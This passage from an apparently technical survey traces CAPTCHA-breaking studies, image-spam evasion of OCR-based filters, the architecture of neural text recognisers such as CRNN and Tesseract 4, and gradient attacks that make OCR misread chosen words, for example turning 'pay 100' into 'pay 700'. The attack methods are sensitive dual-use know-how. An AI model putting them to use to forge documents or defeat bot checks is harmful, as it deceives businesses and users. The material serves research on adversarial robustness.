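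According to the news report *Up to the Challenge*, Blum was pleased with Mori and Malik's result because the method was general. Udi Manber of Yahoo agreed as an academic but said the result left his company with more work. In August 2004, Yahoo replaced the dictionary words with random letters and digits and added connected lines and arcs.

Other sites made similar changes, and each kind of distortion was meant to exploit a particular weakness. Chellapilla and colleagues explain that bending a whole character is meant to defeat template matching, while small ripples along its strokes are meant to defeat classifiers that measure stroke thickness or detect serifs. Text-coloured arcs join neighbouring characters, and background-coloured arcs cut characters into pieces. Random strings prevent a recogniser from using a dictionary to correct its errors.

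### Finding characters and naming them

Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft, which used a CAPTCHA for its own email service, wanted people to succeed about 90% of the time and programs no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The limit for programs is strict because a program that fails can easily try again. With a 1% success rate, it would open an account every hundred attempts on average.

To see where existing designs were weak, they wrote solvers for six of them and measured segmentation and recognition separately. They labelled 2,500 images of each by hand. Simple image processing located the characters, and a convolutional neural network, which learns its own small filters from labelled examples, identified them. If segmentation succeeds with probability $s$ and the network reads each character correctly with probability $r$, the chance of solving a string of $n$ characters is

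$$P=s\,r^n$$

provided that the errors are independent. The last column of the table gives $r^n$, the rate that the same network would reach with perfect segmentation.

| CAPTCHA | Average length | Segmentation correct | Character read correctly | Whole string solved | With perfect segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 7 | 88.8% | 95.9% | 66.2% | 75% |
| Register.com | 5 | 95.4% | 87.1% | 47.8% | 50% |
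| Yahoo, version 2 | 5 | 58.4% | 95.2% | 45.7% | 78% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 4.8 | 56.2% | 90.3% | 34.4% | 61% |
| Ticketmaster | 6.23 | 16.6% | 82.3% | 4.9% | 30% |
| Google | 6.5 | 10.2% | 89.3% | 4.9% | 48% |

Google's design bent the text and set the characters so close together that they often touched, without adding lines or arcs. A flawless character classifier would have raised the solver's success from 4.9% to only 10.2%, while flawless segmentation would have raised it to 48%. The difficulty of segmentation explains why the strong designs were strong, but it does not explain every failure on the easier ones. Chellapilla and colleagues attribute most of the Mailblocks errors to segmentation, but by their own figures segmentation failed on 11% of images, and the solver misread characters in about 25% of the rest.

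Google's images defeated the solver in 95% of attempts, but the design still missed Microsoft's standard by a factor of nearly 500.

Further experiments tested how much distortion a recogniser can tolerate when it is given the character's location. For each setting, the researchers generated 110,000 single characters, trained a network on 90,000 of them and tested it on 10,000. Rotation by up to 45 degrees caused no errors. The strongest ripples raised the error rate to 3.5%, and the strongest bending raised it to 8.1%. Seventy-six office workers at one large software company read strings of eight characters with the same kinds of distortion. They read nearly everything at moderate levels but did very poorly on ripples somewhat weaker than the strongest that the network had handled.

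The comparison favours the network, because people had to find the characters as well as name them, and they saw only one image at each level. Chellapilla and colleagues accept that the comparison is not valid for heavy distortion. Their later paper, *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005), compares people and programs on single characters.

Arcs can make segmentation harder without obscuring the letters. When thick arcs crossed a character, the network's error rate rose from 0.3% to 34% as the number of arcs increased, but people also struggled because the arcs covered much of the letter. Thick arcs that didn't touch the letters hardly affected people or the network. People still read at least 92% of characters, and the network, which received each character already centred, misread no more than 0.4%. However, a solver that has to find the characters itself may mistake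 these arcs for characters.

Microsoft's design therefore scattered arcs among the characters as decoys. If a solver finds 16 candidates for eight characters, it can choose eight of them in 12,870 ways, and with 32 candidates, in more than ten million. Fewer of these choices are plausible, since characters run from left to right and cannot overlap much. The researchers had not yet tested an automatic solver on the design, so they based their case for its security on the number of combinations.

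The evidence that people could use it was also weaker than it looks. In a study with 38 participants, accuracy per character was above 91% on one version and above 89% on a harder one. If errors were independent, a person who reads 91% of characters correctly would type only 47% of eight-character strings correctly. The actual share was probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the worst images, but it could still have been well below the 90% goal.

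### The decoys fail

In *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*, Yan and El Ahmad (2008) tested the version Microsoft was using in the summer of 2007. Their method, developed on 100 images, correctly separated all eight characters in 92% of 500 new images, taking about 80 milliseconds per image on a desktop computer. Assuming that a standard network would read 95% of the separated characters, they estimated that a complete solver would succeed about 61% of the time, some 6,000 times Microsoft's limit. They did not build the recognition stage, but a solver with a much worse classifier would still have far exceeded that limit.

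The decoy arcs failed because people had to be able to read the text. Thick arcs across the letters would have made it illegible, so Microsoft kept the arcs apart from the letters, which made them easy to recognise. They tended to have fewer pixels than characters, lay near the edge of the image and never enclosed a hole as an A or an 8 does. A program could discard most of them using these simple measurements, so it did not need to search through millions of combinations.

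Yan and El Ahmad had earlier read several other CAPTCHAs almost every time by counting the pixels in each separated character, although the best commercial OCR software could not read them. Any test that relies only on standard OCR programs, including *Pessimal Print*, may therefore overstate how well distorted text resists machine reading.

Yahoo's version with connecting lines did no better. Yan and El Ahmad segmented 77% of its images and estimated an overall success rate of about 60%. Google's crowded letters were the most resistant, with 12% of images segmented and an estimated 8.7% solved. Yahoo switched to crowded letters in March 2008, but Yan and El Ahmad segmented about a third of the new images, partly because the width of the text revealed the number of characters. In *The robustness of a new CAPTCHA*, El Ahmad, Yan and Marshall correctly segmented a later design from the file-sharing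 site Megaupload 78% of the time.

Yan and El Ahmad thought that crowding would work better if designers removed the remaining gaps, but crowding also makes text harder for people to read. Under distortion, a joined "cl" resembles a "d" and a joined "rn" resembles an "m", the same confusion that turns "modern" into "modem" in a document reader. They found such ambiguities in 6% of Google's images and about 10% of Yahoo's. An image that a person cannot read with confidence is no longer an adversarial example, and a website that uses it turns away customers as well as programs.

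### Reading without cutting

Segmentation stopped being an obstacle when a recogniser could take in the whole string. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed one at Google to read house numbers in street photographs. From the complete image, their network computes a probability $\lambda(n)$ for each possible number of digits $n$ and, separately, a probability $\pi_i(d)$ that the digit in position $i$ is $d$. A number with the digits $d_1,\dots,d_n$ then has the probability

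$$\lambda(n)\,\pi_1(d_1)\,\pi_2(d_2)\cdots\pi_n(d_n)$$

The network reads "700" by assigning a high probability to a length of three, a 7 in the first position and a 0 in each of the other two. It does not locate the boundaries between digits. Google's internal training set of tens of millions of house numbers did not record the digits' positions, so the network had to learn from only the images and their transcriptions.

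The best version of the network read 96.03% of complete house numbers correctly on a public dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues put human accuracy at about 98%, which the network matched on the 95.64% of images where it was most confident.

They then trained a similar network on the hardest images from reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service, and it transcribed 99.8% of them correctly. Closing the gaps between letters, as Yan and El Ahmad had suggested, gives no protection against a reader that does not rely on gaps. Random strings do not help much either, because the formula treats the characters as independent and uses no dictionary. However, the team included reCAPTCHA staff, who could presumably obtain far more labelled images than an outsider. Chellapilla and colleagues had needed only 2,500 per design, though for a much simpler task. Some later CAPTCHA designers turned to computed perturbations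 instead of heavier clutter.

### Junk mail inside pictures

Email filters of the mid-2000s learned from past mail which words were typical of spam, and scored each new message largely by its words. Spammers responded by putting their advertisements into attached images and keeping telltale words out of the text. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* reports that image spam rose from 10% to 35% of all spam during 2006.

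The obvious response to image spam was to extract the text with OCR. *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (Fumera, Pillai and Roli, 2006) proposed doing this and passing the text to the same kind of classifier that filters already used for the body of an email. This meant using OCR on text produced by people who wanted it to fail.

A spam filter can tolerate many recognition errors because it needs only enough suspicious words to reach a decision. Suppose an advertisement contains ten such words of seven letters each, and OCR misreads each letter independently with probability 10%. OCR then reads a given word correctly with probability $0.9^7$, or 48%, so the filter still receives about five of the ten on average. At a 30% error rate, the expected number falls below one. The spammer therefore has to cause errors across much of the message, unlike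 a fraudster who wants to change one digit on an invoice, but any wrong letters will do.

Spammers used much the same distortions as CAPTCHA designers. *Image spam filtering using textual and visual information* (Fumera, Roli and Biggio, 2007) describes images that people could read but standard OCR could not. After binarisation, these images typically contained broken characters, or specks and lines that interfered with the text. *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2007) examines how a popular open-source filter handled such images.

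Better OCR would only have led spammers to distort the text more heavily, so the same group, at the University of Cagliari, tried to use the distortion as a sign of spam. In an article published by the International Association for Pattern Recognition, they proposed detecting the noise in the image instead of the message. *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information*, by Biggio, Fumera and Pillai, describes two measurements for this purpose. One responds to broken or merged characters, and the other to noise around the characters in the binarised image. In clean print, most letters form a single connected component of roughly the same height, so software can detect fragments, long merged shapes and scattered specks without reading any words.

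Spammers can therefore be caught whether or not they distort the text, because OCR can read a clean image and pass its words to the classifier, and distortion itself attracts suspicion. The approach risks false alarms because faxes and poor photocopies also contain broken letters, so a filter would need other evidence before discarding a message. Biggio and colleagues tested the idea on their own collection of spam images and called the results preliminary. *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection* (2007) also reports only a preliminary evaluation, on a collection that the researchers made public.

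A spammer who could fool OCR without visible clutter would avoid this problem, and gradient attacks come closer to doing that. But they need access to a particular recogniser or a good substitute for it, and Song and Shmatikov's images did not transfer to other recognisers. Spammers could not know which filter each recipient used, so they needed distortions that would disrupt almost any reader that binarised the image and cut it into characters, and this required clutter that everyone could see.

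CAPTCHA designers were also at a disadvantage because they had to choose their distortions first. Once a website published its images, anyone could collect them and train a new recogniser on that style of distortion, as Chellapilla and colleagues did. The order is reversed in a gradient attack on OCR, where the recogniser is already in place and the attacker computes each image to exploit it.

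## Convolutional and recurrent recognisers, 1989 to 2017

A gradient attack needs a reader whose output changes smoothly with its input. Readers like legacy Tesseract are unsuitable because binarisation, connected components and trial cuts change in jumps. Between 1989 and 2017, researchers replaced these stages with neural networks, which had to be smooth to be trainable. They started with the features of single characters and later removed the trial cuts as well.

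### Convolutional networks for single characters

LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained a network on handwritten digits from envelopes handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York. Most earlier systems gave their classifier a list of features, but this network received the image itself, scaled to 16 by 16 pixels.

Its main operation is convolution. A small grid of weights $w$, here 5 by 5, slides over the image $x$, and at each position the network computes

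$$v_{ij}=\tanh\Big(b+\sum_{m,n}w_{mn}\,x_{i+m,\,j+n}\Big)$$

where $b$ is a constant and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. The grid of results is a feature map, which records where a certain detail occurs in the image. A matched filter also slides a grid of weights over the page, but that grid is a picture of a whole character. The network's grids are smaller, and training sets their weights, so they come to respond to useful details such as edges, corners and the ends of strokes.

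A 3 by 3 grid with weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right detects the left edge of a stroke. With ink again written as +1 and paper as −1, the weighted sum is 0 on blank paper or solid ink, and 6 where paper on the left meets ink on the right. Any imbalance an attacker adds between the left and right columns changes the sum. On blank paper, darkening the right column by 8/255 of the pixel range raises it to about 0.19, or 3% of the value for a real edge. Nobody looking at a single feature map would mistake this for an edge, but later layers add up many such values, and an attacker can arrange for them to shift the total in the same direction.

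After each convolution, the 1989 network averages every 2 by 2 block of the feature map into one value, a step now called pooling. The average stays the same if a detail moves one pixel within its block. A detail that crosses into the next block moves one place on a coarser map, where its exact position matters less. Pooling therefore reduces the sensitivity to small shifts that made template matching fragile.

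All positions in a feature map share the same weights, so the network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 parameters to learn. It misclassified 3.4% of the test digits, and all the errors were on handwritten ones. Rejecting 9% of the handwritten digits as doubtful reduced the error rate on the rest to 1%, but the researchers chose the rejection thresholds on the test set, so this figure is optimistic. Postal contractors had already binarised the envelope images and cut out the digits. Faulty cuts caused about half of the network's errors, and wrong labels caused another quarter.

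*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a larger successor, LeNet-5. Its input is 32 by 32 pixels. Six grids of 5 by 5 weights produce six feature maps of 28 by 28, which pooling reduces to 14 by 14. A second convolution combines these into 16 maps of 10 by 10, and pooling reduces them to 5 by 5. Two further layers turn the result into 120 values and then 84.

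LeNet-5 compares the 84 values from its last hidden layer with a fixed 7-by-12-pixel picture of each digit and returns the closest match. This final step is template matching, but on learned features instead of pixels. A plain template's resistance to small pixel changes does not carry over, because those changes pass through the learned layers first.

On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits that the same researchers assembled, LeNet-5 had an error rate of 0.95%. A classifier that computed a single weighted sum of pixels for each digit had an error rate of 12%, and one that compared each image with the nearest stored training image had 5.0%. Adding 540,000 shifted, stretched, squeezed and slanted copies to the training set reduced LeNet-5's error rate to 0.8%. People could easily read several of the 82 digits that it still got wrong. The low error rate shows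 that the network can handle the ordinary variety of handwriting, but it is little evidence of resistance to the computed perturbations that Goodfellow and colleagues later used to defeat digit networks.

### Reading cheques

Handwritten digits on a cheque often touch, so a reader has to separate them before LeNet-5 can classify them. The standard method was to make many more cuts than necessary, score the candidate pieces with the classifier, and search for the sequence of pieces with the best total score.

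Training such a classifier is awkward because it also has to recognise bad cuts. LeCun and colleagues ask whether the right half of a cut-up 4 should count as a 1 or as no character at all. They trained the system on whole strings, passing the gradient of a loss on the final answer back through the scoring of alternative cuts into the network, so nobody had to label the pieces.

The US company NCR built the resulting system into its commercial cheque readers. The paper gives the system's workload as several million cheques a day in the abstract but millions a month in the introduction.

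LeCun and colleagues also described a way to avoid cutting altogether, by sweeping the classifier over every position on the line. This would be slow with most classifiers, but a convolutional network can reuse most of its calculations between neighbouring positions. The sweep produces a sequence of outputs, which another stage converts into characters. Later line readers kept this arrangement and used a recurrent network to interpret the sequence.

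### Passing context along a line

The recogniser divides the line into successive narrow slices, called frames, and represents them by feature vectors $x_1,\dots,x_T$. A frame may contain only part of a letter, and the first stroke of an "m" looks much like that of an "n", so the recogniser has to combine evidence from several frames.

A recurrent network does this with a state $h_t$ that it updates from left to right:

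$$h_t=g(x_t,\,h_{t-1})$$

A recurrent network moves through a line step by step, as the hidden Markov models of earlier line readers did, but its state is a vector of numbers rather than an entry in a fixed list, and training determines what the vector stores. But in a simple recurrent network, the influence of early frames and the training gradient both tend to shrink towards zero over long distances.

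Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory (LSTM) in 1997 to solve this problem. In its usual form, it has a separate memory $c_t$:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The sign $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The network computes a vector of new content, $\tilde c_t$, from the current frame and the previous state. From the same two inputs, it computes the gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$, whose values lie between 0 and 1. These control, respectively, how much old memory to keep, how much new content to add, and how much of the memory to output.

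If the forget gate $f_t$ stays at 0.99, about 90% of a stored value survives ten frames, compared with about 0.1% at 0.5. The gradient along this path shrinks by the same factor, so when the gate stays open, training can connect distant parts of a line, and an attacker's gradient can span the same distance.

A single left-to-right LSTM uses only the context to the left of each frame. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second one that runs from right to left, so each frame has context from both sides. Shi, Bai and Yao (2015), in *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition*, give the example of "il", where the two letters are easier to tell apart by comparing their heights than by examining each alone.

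A reader of this kind doesn't have to find where one character ends and the next begins. It gives every frame a probability for each character, and several frames in a row can all indicate the same "m". OCRopus added an LSTM recogniser in 2013 and had dropped its older, segment-based one by late 2014. *Memory Matters* (2016) describes a recogniser for street scenes that made this change only partly. It used a convolutional network and an LSTM to read words without cutting them into characters, but the convolutional part was trained separately and still needed cropped characters for that training.

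### Connectionist temporal classification

When a recogniser is trained on whole lines, the training data includes the text, such as "pay 100", but not which frames contain the "p". Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006, solves this alignment problem by summing the probabilities of all the alignments that produce the text.

CTC adds a blank symbol to the alphabet, meaning "no new character here". A path $\pi$ assigns one symbol to each frame. To convert a path into text, the reader first merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With "-" for the blank, "aa", "a-" and "-a" all become "a". Identical consecutive characters in the text need a blank between them, so the seven characters of "pay 100" need at least eight frames.

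If $y_t(k)$ is the probability of symbol $k$ in frame $t$, and $B$ is the rule that converts a path into text, the probability of a string $\ell$ and its loss are

$$p(\ell\mid x)=\sum_{\pi:\,B(\pi)=\ell}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T}y_t(\pi_t),\qquad L_{\text{CTC}}=-\ln p(\ell\mid x)$$

Suppose there are two frames and an alphabet of "a" and "b". The network gives these probabilities:

| | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
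| Frame 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Frame 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The three paths for "a" have probabilities of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, for a total of 0.63. Those for "b" have probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, for a total of 0.11. The remaining 0.26 is split among "ab" (0.12), the empty string (0.09) and "ba" (0.05). The loss is about 0.46 for "a" and 2.21 for "b". An attacker who wants the recogniser to output "b" changes the image to reduce the loss for "b".

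With 25 frames and 37 symbols there are about $10^{39}$ paths, too many for a computer to list, but it can keep running totals instead. The string "b" becomes "-b-", with a blank on each side, and $\alpha_t(s)$ is the total probability of all partial paths that have reached position $s$ of this pattern by frame $t$. After the first frame, the totals are 0.3 for the opening blank and 0.1 for the "b". In the second frame, a path can reach "b" from either position, which gives 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.08, or reach the closing blank from "b", which gives 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Their sum is again 0.11. The amount of computation grows with the number of frames times the length of the string, and the gradient takes about as much computation as the loss.

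The loss does not show what text the reader will output. Suppose the attacker has swapped the probabilities of "a" and "b" in the first frame and left the second alone. The text "b" now has probability 0.36, "ba" 0.30 and "a" 0.23. A greedy decoder takes the most probable symbol in each frame, which is "b" and then "a", and returns "ba". Beam search keeps a limited number of promising candidates and adds up the probabilities of paths that lead to the same text, so here it would return "b". The attack therefore succeeds against only one of the two decoders, although the frame probabilities are identical.

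### CRNN, layer by layer

Shi, Bai and Yao combined convolution, LSTMs and CTC in a reader they named CRNN (convolutional recurrent neural network). They trained all its parts together, and many later attacks targeted it. The table follows a word image 100 pixels wide through the network. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each block instead of the average, and batch normalisation rescales values between layers to speed up training.

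| Stage | Height × width afterwards |
|---|---|
| Grey image, scaled to a height of 32 | 32 × 100 |
| Convolution (64 maps), 2 × 2 max-pooling | 16 × 50 |
| Convolution (128 maps), 2 × 2 max-pooling | 8 × 25 |
| Two convolutions (256 maps each), max-pooling of height only | 4 × 25 |
| Two convolutions (512 maps each) with batch normalisation, max-pooling of height only | 2 × 25 |
| 2 × 2 convolution (512 maps) | 1 × about 25 |
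| Two bidirectional LSTM layers (256 units) | about 25 frames |
| CTC output | text |

The later stages pool only the height, which preserves the number of frames. CTC needs at least as many frames as characters, and most English words have fewer than 25 characters, the number of frames available.

Neighbouring frames are only four pixels apart, but the features of each frame depend on a strip of the image 46 pixels wide, calculated from the layers in the table. All the convolutions except the last use 3 by 3 grids, and each layer widens the strip. In a ten-letter word, the strip covers more than four letters, even before the LSTMs pass context along the line.

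CRNN has 8.3 million parameters. It was trained for about 50 hours on eight million computer-generated word images, then tested on photographs. Without a word list, it read 78.2% of the words correctly on IIIT5K, a collection of 3,000 word images from the web, and 89.4% on a set of 860 words from a 2003 competition. When it had to choose from 50 candidate words for each image, its accuracy on IIIT5K rose to 97.6%. An attack on a reader with such a list can only change its output to another word on the list.

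CRNN works directly on grey images, without binarisation. Shi and colleagues trained a smaller version to read musical notes and compared it with two commercial programs on 200 phone photographs of printed scores. It read 84.0% of the fragments without error, against 43.5% and 20.4% for the commercial programs. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the gap to binarisation, which often failed in poor light. Removing binarisation made the recogniser more robust to bad photographs, but it also removed the filter that had erased almost all of Song and Shmatikov's perturbation in OCRopus.

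### Attention decoders

*Robust Scene Text Recognition with Automatic Rectification* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes RARE, a reader for slanted and curved words. A first network estimates the positions of control points along the top and bottom edges of the word. A smooth warp then moves these points onto two straight lines, which straightens the text. The training images need no control-point labels because the recogniser's gradient also trains the first network. An attacker can compute gradients through that network too, so changing a few pixels could also shift the control points and bend the whole word.

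RARE then computes frame features $h_1,\dots,h_L$ with convolutions and a bidirectional LSTM, much as CRNN does, but it writes the text one character at a time. At step $t$, it computes weights $\alpha_{ti}$ that add up to 1 and determine how much each frame contributes:

$$g_t=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\alpha_{ti}h_i,\qquad s_t=\mathrm{GRU}(\ell_{t-1},\,g_t,\,s_{t-1}),\qquad p_t=\mathrm{softmax}(W^{\top}s_t)$$

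The GRU is similar to the LSTM but simpler. It updates the state $s_t$ from the previous character $\ell_{t-1}$, the weighted features $g_t$ and the previous state. The softmax function converts the result into a probability for each letter, each digit and an end symbol that stops the output. During training, $\ell_{t-1}$ is the true previous character, but in use it is the reader's own previous output, which may be wrong.

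Xu, Chen and colleagues, in *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, set out the losses that an attacker faces with each type of output. For an attention decoder, the loss is

$$L_{\text{att}}=-\sum_{t}\ln p(\ell_t\mid x,\,\ell_1,\dots,\ell_{t-1})$$

For a given image, CTC treats the frames as independent and multiplies their probabilities, while an attention decoder makes each character depend on those before it. For example, a smudged word could equally well be "at" or "is". Ignoring blanks, a CTC reader that gives equal probability to "a" and "i" in one frame and to "t" and "s" in the next must assign 0.25 to each of "at", "as", "it" and "is". An attention decoder can assign 0.5 to "at" and 0.5 to "is", because its second letter depends on its first. CTC assumes independence only in this last step. Its frame probabilities come from features that share context across the line, so changing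 one letter in the image can still change the probabilities for another.

Because each prediction depends on earlier characters, changing the first letter may lead the decoder to continue with letters that usually follow the wrong one. This makes an untargeted attack easier, but in a targeted attack it may change later letters that the attacker wanted to keep. An attacker can also cut the text short by raising the end symbol's probability too early, or make the text run on by suppressing it.

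*What Is Wrong With Scene Text Recognition Model Comparisons?* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2019) tested 24 combinations of components on the same data. The most accurate one later became known as TRBA, after its four stages: a thin-plate-spline transformation like RARE's warp, a ResNet-type convolutional network, a bidirectional LSTM and an attention decoder. STAR-Net has the same first three stages but a CTC output, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the decoder.

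| Reader | Output | IIIT5K | CUTE80 (mostly curved text) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | CTC | 82.9% | 65.5% | 4.4 ms |
| STAR-Net | CTC | 87.0% | 71.7% | 10.9 ms |
| RARE | attention | 86.2% | 70.4% | 23.6 ms |
| TRBA | attention | 87.9% | 74.0% | 27.6 ms |

Replacing CTC with attention improved accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on IIIT5K and 2.3 on CUTE80, but made reading take about two and a half times as long. The CUTE80 gain amounts to only about seven of the 288 test images, though Baek and colleagues averaged five training runs. Most of TRBA's advantage over CRNN comes from the other components.

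Training data also matters. Baek and colleagues' CRNN scored almost five points higher on IIIT5K than the original paper's, at least partly because they trained it on two synthetic collections totalling 14.4 million images. *What If We Only Use Real Datasets for Scene Text Recognition?* (2021) retrained CRNN and TRBA on photographs alone. CRNN's accuracy over six benchmarks fell from 75.8% with synthetic data to 74.8%, while TRBA's rose from 85.7% to 86.6%. Two readers with the same name and architecture can therefore have quite different parameters, and an attack that works on one may not work on the other.

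### The line model in Tesseract 4

Tesseract's neural engine also uses CTC, but its convolutional part is much smaller than CRNN's. Song and Shmatikov list its layers for a greyscale image of a text line with height $h$ and width $w$.

| Layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 3 × 3 convolution with tanh, 16 maps | $h \times w \times 16$ |
| 3 × 3 max-pooling | $h/3 \times w/3 \times 16$ |
| LSTM along each column, 64 units, keeping only the last step | $w/3 \times 64$ |
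| LSTM from left to right, 96 units | $w/3 \times 96$ |
| LSTM from right to left, 96 units | $w/3 \times 96$ |
| LSTM from left to right, 512 units | $w/3 \times 512$ |
| Output layer | $w/3 \times 111$ |

The first LSTM runs along each column of the pooled maps and condenses it into 64 numbers, which turns the image into a sequence of frames. The other three run along the line in alternating directions. The last layer gives each frame a probability for each of 111 symbols, and beam search uses these probabilities to find the text. The 400-pixel-wide invoice strip from the first section becomes about 133 frames.

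In Tesseract, each frame entering the horizontal LSTMs draws on a strip only five pixels wide, compared with 46 in CRNN. This strip is often narrower than a letter, so nearly all of Tesseract's context comes from its LSTMs. The left-to-right pass carries information to the end of the line and the right-to-left pass carries it back, so after the first two horizontal passes every frame can depend on the entire line.

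Tesseract's developers trained the model on pages rendered from text collected from the web and published its parameters. Song and Shmatikov chose Tesseract partly for this reason.

### Gradients from the text to the pixels

LeCun and colleagues had explained in 1998 how to train a chain of modules together. Let $X_n=F_n(W_n,X_{n-1})$ be the output of module $n$, with parameters $W_n$ and the image as $X_0$. If every module is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, the gradient of the loss passes backwards through the chain:

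$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X_{n-1}}=\Big(\frac{\partial F_n}{\partial X_{n-1}}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial X_n}$$

Training uses these gradients to adjust the parameters, so backpropagation can stop at the first layer. One more multiplication gives $\partial L/\partial X_0$, the gradient that FGSM and PGD need, and the software that trains a CRNN can compute it without modification.

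In the legacy Tesseract engine, this chain would break at binarisation. A threshold's output changes only when a pixel crosses it, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and can't show an attacker which pixels to change. An attacker could still join an "r" to an "n" with one dark pixel, but would have to find that pixel by trial and error or from knowledge of the algorithm. In a neural line reader, the attacker can compute how every pixel on the line affects the probability of "m" and change many of them slightly.

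The gradient accounts only for the recogniser. Page layout analysis runs before the recogniser and the decoder runs after it, and some systems still binarise the page. Song and Shmatikov assumed that the attacker knew these stages too.

CRNN and Tesseract both use context, so a pixel beside one character can affect the reading of another. This lets the attacker spread the perturbation over neighbouring letters, but a change meant to turn the 1 in "pay 100" into a 7 may also disturb the "y" or the zeros, so the attacker has to optimise the loss of the complete string "pay 700" over the whole line.

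## The first gradient attacks on deep text recognisers, 2018 to 2020

Researchers used gradients to fool readers of single handwritten digits several years before they tried whole lines of text. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes a classifier $f$ give a chosen wrong label $l$ to an image $x$ of $m$ pixels:

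$$\min_r\ \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

A classifier's predicted label changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the requirement that the classifier predict the target label with a loss, added this loss to the size of the perturbation, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful perturbation. Later attacks on text recognisers also trade off loss against distortion.

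One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, misread 1.64% of the MNIST test digits. Changes with a root mean square of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise about five times as strong caused errors on only 5% of them. In another test, with noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, 51% of the classifications were still correct.

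Goodfellow and colleagues needed larger changes because their fast gradient sign method takes a single step. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.25, which leaves the digits easy for people to read because they are almost purely black and white. A simple weighted-sum classifier that misread 1.6% of unaltered 3s and 7s misread 99% of the altered ones. The larger network that misread 89.4% of such altered digits had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, so rejecting low-confidence readings would have caught few of them.

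By 2016, Carlini and Wagner could make a convolutional network read a digit as any wrong digit they chose, with a 100% success rate. The network read 99.5% of clean digits correctly. The average L2 norm of the change was 3.5 for a random wrong label and 6.0 for the hardest one. Undefended digit classifiers are still this fragile. Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025) used a strong version of the same attack in *TopoReformer* to reduce an MNIST classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to 4.3%. PGD with a limit of 0.01 per pixel left the score at 96.6%, so the damage depends on the size of the allowed change as well as the method.

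### Why pasted characters fail

If a reader classifies one character at a time, a forger could prepare an altered 1 that it misclassifies as a 7 and paste it into any invoice. Song and Shmatikov found that this does not work on Tesseract's neural engine, which reads each character in the context of its line. For the same reason, an attacker cannot simply move an altered word to another document, and has to optimise the image of the complete line each time.

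Tesseract recognises each line separately, so changing one line does not affect how it reads the others. Song and Shmatikov could therefore attack a long document by rendering it as an image, optimising the few lines that contained their chosen words, and putting those lines back in place.

### Turning words into their opposites

Song and Shmatikov's attack on a line minimises

$$c\,L_{\text{CTC}}(f(x'),t')+\|x'-x\|_2^2,\qquad x'\in[-1,1]^p$$

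where $x$ is the clean line, $x'$ the altered one, $t'$ the attacker's string and $p$ the number of pixels. Because the CTC loss covers all alignments, the attacker does not have to decide which frames should contain which letters.

To keep the pixels in range, they adapted Carlini and Wagner's substitution. For pixel values between $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$, its correct form is

$$x'=\alpha\tanh(\omega)+\beta,\qquad \alpha=\frac{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}{2},\quad \beta=\frac{x_{\max}+x_{\min}}{2}$$

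and the attacker adjusts $\omega$ freely. Tesseract's pixels run from −1 to 1, so this is simply $x'=\tanh(\omega)$. The formula in the paper divides the right-hand side by two once more, which would confine every pixel to the range from −0.5 to 0.5 and turn both black ink and white paper grey. A thousand white pixels would then contribute at least 15.8 to the L2 norm. The distances that Song and Shmatikov report are around 3, so their program presumably used the correct form.

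The substitution causes a problem on printed text because nearly all the pixels of a rendered page are pure black or pure white. The slope of tanh is zero at those values, so the gradient with respect to $\omega$ vanishes. Carlini and Wagner avoid these extremes by making the tanh range slightly wider than the valid pixel range.

Song and Shmatikov copied Tesseract's published parameters into their own program to compute the gradients, then tested the finished images on Tesseract itself. They ran 1,000 steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each pixel, and set $c$ to 20. At that setting, a typical final distortion of 3.1 (9.6 when squared) adds as much to the objective as a CTC loss of 0.48, so the attack puts much more weight on success than on keeping the change faint.

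They chose targets from pairs of antonyms in WordNet, a lexical database of English, keeping only pairs that look alike. The edit distance between the two words could be at most 2 for words of up to five letters, 3 for six to nine letters, and 4 for longer words. This left 120 pairs, such as "presence" and "absence" or "ascend" and "descend". Both words had to be the same part of speech, so that swapping them would not break the grammar.

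An altered sentence can be grammatical but absurd. In Song and Shmatikov's example, the attack could change "fired" to "hired" in "They carelessly fired the barn". They suggest scoring the altered sentence with a language model and abandoning replacements that make it too improbable. This would catch "hired the barn", but it would help less with a sentence that is fluent on its own and contradicts the next paragraph. They say fully checking a document's meaning is non-trivial and mention that people could do it instead.

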